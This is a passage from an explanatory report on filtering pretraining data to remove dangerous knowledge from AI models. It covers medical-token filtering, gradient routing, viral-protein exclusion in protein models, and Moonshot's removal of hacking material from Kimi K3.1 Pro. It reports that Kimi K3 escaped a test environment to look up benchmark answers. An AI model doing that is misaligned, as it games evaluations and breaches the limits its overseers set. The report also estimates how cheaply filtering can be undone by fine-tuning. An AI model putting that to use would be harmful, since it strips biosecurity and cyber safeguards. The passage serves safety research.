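To calculate the slowdown, the researchers plotted medical loss against training computation for unfiltered models of several sizes and found where the curve reached the filtered model's loss. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation.

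If the amount of text grows in step with the number of parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so these factors can be converted into model sizes. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering is about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the one with token removal is about as good as an unfiltered model of 22 million. The smallest model in the series is far larger than 22 million parameters, so the factor of 7,000 probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve beyond its last measured point, which makes "thousands of times" a fairer description than the exact number.

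The measure also favours token filtering. Loss masking acts directly on the loss at medical tokens, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives it an advantage. They also removed the non-medical tokens from the medical test papers, using the same labelling method they had used to train their filter, so they measured loss only on the kind of token the filter targets. The exams and health questions don't have this problem, and on those there was still a gap between token and document filtering, but it was much smaller than 7,000 against 30.

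Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language among the excluded subjects. They suggest this happens because a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning grammar and common phrases, which it can pick up from other texts. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its further improvement comes from facts specific to the subject, which a filtered model has no access to. Rathi and Radford's larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than the smaller ones, but filtered models improved with size much more slowly than unfiltered models did.

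Studies disagree on how much training it takes to restore excluded knowledge, but both this one and Deep Ignorance found that filtering withstands retraining better than methods applied after the original training. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU, an unlearning technique that scrambles internal activity. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. Filtering had a stronger initial effect on larger models, but they needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, whichever defence they had.

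Filtering also has to start early. When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown shrank by a factor of about ten. Filtering only the midtraining data should therefore have a much weaker effect.

### What label errors do

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford added more of them by flipping a random share of the classifier's decisions, r. The new error rate is:

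error = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error from 11% to about 19%. Models of up to 521 million parameters were then trained on data from the noisier filters. The first additional errors sharply reduced the compute slowdown, and further errors made less difference once the labels were already poor.

A lower threshold can compensate by removing nearly all of the medical text while leaving plenty of text on most other subjects for a large enough model to learn from. In the experiments, more aggressive filters gave a better balance between medical ignorance and general ability as the models grew, though every model became somewhat worse at everything else.

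The evidence that this would compensate for a bad classifier is indirect, because Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, not of a deliberately bad one. In a separate comparison, where every classifier removed exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones made better filters.

A token classifier can be trained on rougher labels than the ones it produces. When Claude labelled entire sentences or documents and every token inherited that label, the token classifiers were only slightly worse. Token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, also became more accurate than the weak classifier that supplied their training labels. Rough labels could therefore be useful for subjects where no autoencoder has suitable features.

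Larger models learn more from each example, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this makes text missed by a filter more dangerous as models grow. They point to research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If they are right, a larger model needs a more accurate filter for the same protection. The medical results show no such effect up to 1.8 billion parameters, despite the 11% error rate. Rathi and Radford accept that it could appear at larger sizes, or that a capable model could learn the filtered subject from a few texts in its prompt. They think filtering would still help in the second case, because the model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. That helps only developers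 who can monitor the model, so it does not address O'Brien's worry about open-weight models.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering might also make a model harder to control. A model that has learned nothing about a subject may not recognise a question about it, and so may fail to refuse. Studies of toxic text had similarly found that models exposed to less of it were harder to train to handle it properly.

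Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests as usual, then trying new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model correctly refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Its errors were less severe when the models had to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

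The researchers argue that the model with token removal has an easier task than it seems. It has to separate words it has trained on from words it has not, and "amoxicillin" looks different from "ferry" to a model that has rarely seen the first. Toxic text, by contrast, mostly uses ordinary words in an offensive way, and a filtered model has still trained on those words. This would also explain the weaker result with loss masking, since the medical words were in that model's input throughout training.

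The same explanation predicts that the model should struggle to tell one branch of medicine from another, because all medical words would be equally strange to it. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their 61-million-parameter models to separate papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The classifiers did substantially worse with token-filtered models than with unfiltered or document-filtered ones. A developer could therefore have trouble teaching a token-filtered model to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering usefully about strokes. However, this result comes only from the smallest models. Small token-filtered models also did worse on the broader task of telling medical from non-medical tokens, but the gap closed as the models grew.

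### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering at either level removes only the text that a classifier finds. A developer can instead train on the unwanted text, confine what the model learns from it to a reserved group of parameters, and delete those parameters afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. The method uses each text's label to block or weaken some of the parameter changes that the text would normally cause, so that most of what the model learns about the unwanted subject is stored in the reserved parameters.

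Its main attraction is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled texts first makes the reserved parameters specialise in the subject. When the model then trains on an unlabelled text on that subject, those parameters already help to predict it, which leaves less error for the other parameters to learn from. In one test, the researchers routed a single token, "California", to one position in the internal activity of a model with 303 million parameters. Words they had not routed, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became strongly associated with that position.

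Researchers tested ways of removing knowledge, including filtering and gradient routing, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When every forest story was labeled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

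The early method was imprecise in their largest test, which targeted virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved parameters raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief retraining on ordinary text undid most of that damage. After further training on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The knowledge was largely in the reserved parameters, but training on two papers is a very weak attempt to recover it.

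Shilov and colleagues developed a less damaging version and tested more thoroughly how well it tolerates missing labels. They divide the training text into three groups. Text that clearly belongs to the forget domain updates only the reserved parameters. Text that clearly belongs to the retain domain passes through the model with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Text that doesn't clearly belong to either domain trains the whole model as usual.

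In their first experiment, they removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured leakage, the share of it that effectively reached the parameters they kept:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish, were unlabelled, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model trains on all of it normally. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model finished slightly worse at English than a filtered model,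 about as good as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

The second experiment was closer to real use. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. Their method produced a higher loss on biology than either a filter that removed all biology articles or a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, probably because articles on those subjects contain some biology, which the reserved parameters absorbed. The reduction in general knowledge was equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training computation; the paper gives both figures in different places.

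The method did not make biology harder to relearn than strict filtering did. Both models needed about 92 million biology tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the simpler filter and 13 million for RMU. Part of the model's apparent resistance to relearning may come from its weaker general ability. In the later stages, it relearned biology at a similar rate to a filtered model that the team had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge.

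Roland and colleagues used gradient routing to produce several versions of a model from one training run. They added a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A trusted laboratory could use the model with its virology module, while the public used it without. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version, so five versions would take five times as much compute. The modules can work in any combination, which gives 16 versions. A developer releasing an open-weight model could delete the modules first.

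Roland's team measured success with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss as the model being tested. This is close to the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, although Roland's team compared models of one size at different points in training. When every text had a correct label, the modules matched filtering closely. When the team withheld half of the labels from an 800-million-parameter model's training data, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.85 on the excluded subjects, so the model knew about as much as an unfiltered one after 85% of its training. The modular model's ratio was 0.60. The weak result for filtering fits OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, where halving several biology datasets made no substantial difference.

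A ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, but the measurements differ too much to compare it directly with the apparently much larger effect of a 7,000-fold slowdown. Each removable subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text, so even the unfiltered model had learned few specialised facts that the filtered models could lack. Roland and colleagues also measured loss over all the words in a paper, including the many that a model can predict from general scientific English.

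Gradient routing shares some weaknesses with filtering. Shilov and colleagues expect their model to use dangerous text in a prompt just as a filtered model does. None of the three studies tested whether post-training would weaken the separation between the reserved parameters and the rest, and Roland's team warns that closely related subjects may be impossible to separate by any method. When the labels were complete, Roland's team got nearly the same results as with their modules from a simpler method, which was to train a model without the four subjects and then add each one through a small set of extra parameters. The modules did better when the model had to combine several subjects and when labels were missing, so a developer with a reliable classifier and few versions to serve would gain little from the added complexity.

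## Leaving out viral proteins, and the cost of putting them back

Developers also filter the training data of models that learn from biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns to predict amino acids in these strings much as a text model learns to predict words. In one common design, the training software hides some letters and the model predicts them from the letters on either side. To do this well, the model has to learn which amino acids a protein needs to fold and work.

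The same knowledge could help somebody design a more dangerous virus. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes particular concern about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Some developers have therefore left viral data out. The makers of ESM3-open, an open-weight model that designs proteins, removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The developers of Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

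Such exclusions are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of the biological models that are not general language models have any safeguards. Some developers keep viral data on purpose. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built to study viruses. The developers judged the risk low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans.

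### Five model sizes and four filters

Researchers had already fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of its abilities, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both filtered and unfiltered models so they could compare them. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens, counting each amino acid as one token.

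Their filters needed no word list and no text classifier, because the public database they used records which organism each protein comes from. They built four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| Proteins removed | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
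| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

They tested the models in three ways. The first test measured each model's loss in predicting hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that were not in its training data.

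The second tested whether a model could predict the effects of mutations. It used 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. The researchers compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the laboratory ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The third concerned the shape of the folded protein. Amino acids far apart along the chain can end up next to each other when it folds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find such pairs from the model's internal activity and measured how many of its most confident predictions were right.

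### What the models lost

Removing all viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the damage grew with model size:

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in mutation correlation | Fall in precision on folded contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material fall |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material fall |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 1.58 points |
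| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 1.70 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 2.80 points |

One caption in the paper reverses the sign of the loss, but the rest of the paper confirms that these changes are for the worse. A rise of 0.173 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. The changes on the mutation test are statistically clear only at the two largest sizes.

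Performance on other proteins hardly changed. The loss changed by at most 0.008 at any size, which is less than 1% in the same terms. Even the broadest filter, which also removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, had almost no effect on this loss. At the two largest sizes, removing the viral proteins slightly improved predictions of folded contacts in non-viral proteins.

The gap widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins than the filtered ones. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations (uncertainty range 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on non-viral mutations. Rathi and Radford, and later Roland and colleagues, had found the same trend in text models. The gap was also still growing when training ended. The original ESM-2 models trained for more than three times as many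 steps, so the effect would probably be larger in a full-length run.

The damage varied widely between viral families, which the averages don't show. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about 77.5% of the total rise in loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Retroviruses were also the only family whose mutation predictions clearly got worse. The likely reason is that the unfiltered model performed best on retroviruses, so its performance there had the most room to fall.

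The choice of test proteins makes the average effect look larger. Retroviruses account for about 3% of the viral sequences removed but 18% of the viral test proteins, because the team drew similar numbers from several groups of viruses of very different sizes. Weighting each group by its share of the removed sequences would lower the average rise in loss at 650 million parameters from 0.125 to at most about 0.07. The team had good reason to give human viruses extra weight, but the rise was only 0.070 on proteins from pathogens that governments list as especially dangerous, and 0.008 on those from influenza A. Filtering therefore made predictions for these viruses only slightly worse, at least in this model family, which predicts viral proteins less well than some others do.

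A narrow filter had much of the effect of a broad one. At 650 million parameters, removing only the viral families that infect humans raised the viral loss by 0.102, while the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised it by 0.161. The narrower filters mostly harmed predictions for the families they removed and had little effect on predictions for other viral families. One objection to filtering is that a capable model could rebuild the missing knowledge from the remaining data. These models did not readily do so, but they are small and do not reason about what they have learned.

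### Restoring the missing knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins the filter had removed. At every model size, average performance on hidden amino acids and on viral mutations returned to the level of the unfiltered models after at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the original training.

Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids cost the most. It took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which the team prices at 47 to 79 US dollars. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. Restoring its mutation predictions cost less than a third of the upper figure. For models of 35 million parameters or fewer, the whole recovery cost less than 15 cents. The 79-dollar figure applies to the slowest group to recover, mainly viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, predictions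 for viruses that infect humans recovered with much less computation.

At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This was more than filtering had changed it, but far less than the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that fine-tuning closed. Scores on some individual mutation tests stayed below the unfiltered model's. When trained further on laboratory measurements, though, the restored model performed almost exactly like one trained on unfiltered data.

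Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on harmless measurements of non-viral mutations restored part of the lost ability. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The tests probably explain the difference, since a model can get better at ranking mutations in general, but answering a question about a specific viral fact requires knowing that fact. The unfiltered model also improved with the harmless training and stayed ahead, so filtering still had some effect.

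The team tried only one way of undoing the filter, and an easier one may exist. For example, some protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction, and they might be able to use the missing viral proteins that way, just as the Deep Ignorance models could use abstracts in their prompts. The tests also measure prediction rather than harm. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that models which only fill in single positions are less dangerous than ones that generate whole sequences. Its own models are of the first kind, though their training data include human pathogens.

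### Harder to undo than other defences, but still cheap

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filter in Deep Ignorance. They assume that the 17 hours on two processors reported by O'Brien's team covered four fine-tuning runs in total. One run would then take close to 10 processor-hours and cost about 50 dollars, and they conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than 100 dollars. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be about 170 dollars. Either amount would pay for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which restored only part of the missing knowledge.

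Yet Maiwald and colleagues also describe filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far for open-weight models, and say that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing post-training defences. Both claims can be true because post-training defences are even cheaper to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier ones struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning. If 10,000 steps cost 50 dollars, 36 steps cost 18 cents. A defence that lasts for 10,000 steps is nearly 300 times as resistant as one that lasts for 36, but almost anyone could still afford to break it.

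The direct comparisons also found a smaller advantage than "orders of magnitude" suggests. O'Brien's team claimed an advantage of more than tenfold, which UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats, and Rathi and Radford's best filter took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning did. A developer choosing between defences can reasonably prefer filtering on these numbers, but they give little reassurance about an attacker with a few hundred dollars.

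The low price depends on the attacker already having suitable data, an assumption Maiwald and colleagues state openly. For text about biological threats, obtaining that data may be the main expense, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost thousands of times as much to make as the estimated computing bill. The assumption is more reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

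An attacker also needs the skill to fine-tune a model. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers lack this skill, but AI systems could make up for that. GovAI warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models. It expects data filtering to slow or deter misuse rather than block it.

If the data is scarce, restricting access to it may protect better than filtering alone. Axios reports on a February 2026 proposal to restrict a narrow band of biological data while leaving most such data open. Maiwald and colleagues find their results encouraging for such controls because their models needed data from a viral family to predict it well. Restrictions on new data would do little to limit access to sequences that anyone can already download.

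### Whether larger models need more data to recover

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for hidden amino acids, though they had expected larger models to recover from less data. The larger models did learn more from each fine-tuning step, but filtering had also left them further behind, and this outweighed the faster learning.

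Converting the computing costs for the slowest group of viruses back into tokens gives the share of pretraining that recovery required:

| Parameters | Recovery data as a share of pretraining data |
|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | at most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

The rise is clear up to 650 million parameters. The last two ranges overlap, so the results don't show whether the rise continued. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

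Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams set the amount of pretraining data. Maiwald's team used the same 315 billion tokens for every model size, so any increase in recovery data is also an increase relative to pretraining data. Rathi and Radford increased pretraining data in proportion to model size, so a model 30 times larger trains on about 30 times as much text. Even if that model needs 20 times as much recovery data, the amount falls relative to its pretraining data.

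If pretraining data had grown in step with model size, the share would have fallen for the protein models too. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the models grew 4.3-fold, while the recovery data grew between 2.3-fold and fourfold. This is only a rough check, because a different amount of pretraining would also have changed how much each model lost through filtering.

The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Rathi and Radford's models predicted the next token of medical text, while the protein models filled gaps using context from both sides. Rathi and Radford also chose the fine-tuning settings that let each model recover fastest. Maiwald's team used the same settings for every model size, which may have overstated how much fine-tuning some models needed to recover.

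An attacker cares more about the total cost of putting viral proteins back than about that cost as a share of pretraining. In the protein study, the total rose from cents to tens of dollars as the models grew, partly because each token costs more to process in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But specialised biological models are smaller than the leading general-purpose systems, so the cost currently protects them little.

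## Leaving out hacking material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the filtered models described so far were small and trained as research experiments, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is a commercial product with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced it on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the parameters by 4 November. The company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general programming tasks.

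Hacking was already a sensitive subject for the company. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, writes that Kimi K3, the previous model, drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China had also just proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware, according to The Indian Express.

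### Which stages Moonshot filtered

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an AI-assisted newsletter article, gives the fullest account of the filtering. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced the improvement to security-related texts in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both the texts and the tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* names the same two stages. Neither account describes a filter on the pretraining data.

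Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the new model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 learned about computer security in pretraining was presumably still in the model when the filtering began. Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost much of its effect when it started late, and Moonshot's filter apparently started even later.

Filtering reinforcement learning also differs from filtering text. A reinforcement-learning environment is software in which the model attempts a task and an automatic check decides the reward. For example, the model might receive a broken program and earn a reward if its repaired version passes a set of tests. Excluding an environment removes practice at a task, but the model may get much of the same practice elsewhere. K3.1 Pro trained on hundreds of kinds of task, many of which reward reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and trying again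 after a failure, habits that are also useful in hacking.

Sorting the environments is difficult for the same reason. For example, a task might require the model to fix a web shop that sometimes shows one customer another customer's order. A developer could classify this as ordinary bug fixing or as security, and the model would learn the same thing from it either way.

### Seventeen tasks instead of nineteen

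Moonshot measured the effect on a private benchmark called xdev-bench-hard. According to Maier, each task involves a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the exclusions solved 90.5%.

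The success rate fell by about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs one particular target is twice as likely to fail. If attempts are independent, an attacker who needs only one of two targets succeeds 96% of the time, down from 99%.

The published scores also suggest that the benchmark is very small. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reproduces Moonshot's results for two rival open-weight models, and Constantin gives the score for K3. All five figures match a whole number of tasks out of 21:

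| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the exclusions | 90.5% | 19 |

A benchmark of 42 tasks, or another multiple of 21, would also fit, but 21 is the simplest explanation. If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of the filtering is two tasks. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much by luck, so the result is weak evidence that the exclusions had any effect. The improvement over K3 is too large to explain by luck. The unfiltered version solved 12 more tasks than K3 and the released model solved 10 more, so at face value the exclusions prevented about a sixth of the gain.

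The true effect could also be larger or smaller than the measured drop. The unfiltered version scored close to perfect, so the benchmark could understate its advantage. Maier calls that version a checkpoint, meaning a saved state of a model in training, and The Indian Express calls it a similar version, so it may have differed from the released model in more than its data. The removed material may also have included articles about the security flaws used in the benchmark, in which case part of the drop came from losing those answers rather than from weaker hacking skill.

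The comparison also doesn't show whether leaving out the security material made the model worse at ordinary programming. The released model is strong at programming by Moonshot's own measurements, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind the 66.4% that the company gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot would have to publish the unfiltered version's score on the same test to show whether the exclusions made a difference.

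### Outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the earlier Kimi K3 together in July. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models get credit for partial progress towards taking control of the program. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 did not take full control in any of the tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average.

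The institutes also placed K3 in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models reached step 28.5. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the end. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

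K3 took full control in a third of the tasks in Moonshot's private benchmark but in none of the institutes' 41 tasks. The software differed, and so may the number of attempts, the hints and the computation allowed. Still, K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on the private benchmark doesn't mean that it can exploit 81% of recent flaws. In Moonshot's own tests, reported by IT之家, the model scored 74.7% on ExploitBench but only 20.7% on ExploitGym, a larger collection of 898 tasks.

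The ExploitBench figure is more worrying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading US models' average in the July test as 76.2%. Moonshot and the institutes may have run the benchmark differently, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that within about three months, a model with filtered training data had almost matched the July performance of the best closed models.

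The Decoder also suggests that K3's training data may have had an accidental gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking, which could explain why K3 was much better at general programming than at exploiting flaws. If there was such a gap, later training largely closed it despite the exclusions.

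Moonshot kept its promise to publish the parameters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The same day, IT之家 reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which compares models by how well they serve real users. The ranking is based on more than 17,500 sessions of general work and does not measure hacking. Outsiders can now run security tests on the released model, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check what the exclusions achieved.

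### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best at removing precise facts, and some security knowledge is of this kind, including the details of an individual flaw. But a model can often read those details during a task, as the Deep Ignorance models did with abstracts. Moonshot's benchmark included the source code and a hint in the prompt for every task.

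The prompt does not supply the skill of working out how a program behaves in circumstances its author never considered. Programmers need the same skill to fix faults. To fix a web shop that confuses two customers, a programmer has to understand how the confusion happens, and anyone who understands that also knows how to see a stranger's orders. Fixing the fault and exploiting it differ only after most of the difficult thinking is done. To remove the skill, a developer would have to exclude debugging and code review from the training data, which would ruin the product.

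The forget domain in Deep Ignorance was a specialised branch of biology whose absence few customers would notice, whereas K3.1 Pro is mainly for programming. Roland and colleagues managed to exclude cybersecurity from their small models, but they measured this by how well the models predicted texts on the subject. A model could do badly on that measure and still find a flaw in code.

This would explain why K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement despite the exclusions, but so would an incomplete filter. Security advice is scattered through programming manuals, discussions of code changes and bug reports, and a filter designed to preserve general programming would probably keep much of it. As with gpt-oss and biology, what remained may have been enough for the model to learn from. Moonshot could tell the two explanations apart by measuring the filter's recall, or by training another version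 with a much stricter filter. If that version were just as good at exploiting flaws, general programming skill would be the more likely cause.

### The defenders' case

Moonshot also argues that some of this ability should stay in open-weight models so that more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The company says capability should spread gradually and that it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledges the model can still identify security flaws. Moonshot's claims for the filter are modest, although O'Brien named K3.1 Pro as a possible case of a company relying too much on filtering.

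Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder. A defender who can run a model privately doesn't have to send confidential code to another company or depend on which security questions that company allows.

Exclusion may hurt defenders more than attackers. A team reviewing its own software wants to find every flaw, while an attacker may need only one. If the doubled failure rate applied equally to finding flaws for repair, the team would miss twice as many, while an attacker with several possible targets would barely be affected. This is only an illustration, because Moonshot's benchmark measures exploitation rather than repair. A determined attacker could also fine-tune the model on the missing material, whereas most defenders would use it unmodified.

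The counterargument is that repairs take time. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out that the same capability could help defenders find flaws before attackers do, or speed up attacks on the many systems still unrepaired. The US company suggests giving vetted defenders access first, or offering a model through a monitored service before publishing its parameters. This gives defenders a head start without removing the skill from the model, but it does little for unvetted organisations, such as a small firm with old software and no security staff.

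### How other open-weight developers decide

Moonshot's standard is relative to other developers' models. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the released model was behind it, probably by one task. According to Maier, the company also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer can meet such a standard with increasingly dangerous models as long as its rivals' models improve too.

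Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, considers this kind of test necessary but insufficient. It also asked whether existing dangers would be easier to exploit because the models can be customised, are easy to access, or can handle images and sound. It describes removing dangerous abilities through pretraining data as an open research question, and mentions it only for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge. Hacking depends less on such knowledge than biology does.

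The company based its decision to release Inkling mainly on testing. Its staff and four outside organisations examined the models, and the company fine-tuned them to see how dangerous an outsider could make them. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI used both filtering and worst-case fine-tuning for gpt-oss.

Moonshot's 81% figure is for K3.1 Pro as released, before any further training. A test like Thinking Machines Lab's would show how much of the missing performance an outsider could restore. The model's size offers some protection. IT之家 puts the full set of parameters at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too large for an ordinary home computer. This stops casual users from running the model, but not a criminal group or government that can rent the necessary machines.

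## Leaving out toxic text: cleaner output and new gaps

Developers were filtering obscene and abusive text, which researchers call toxic, out of their corpora years before they filtered out text on virology or hacking. They use toxicity filters to change how a model talks, whereas the filters described so far targeted what a model knows or can do. Most of the studies below identify toxic text with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. It scores a text between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

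### C4 and its list of bad words

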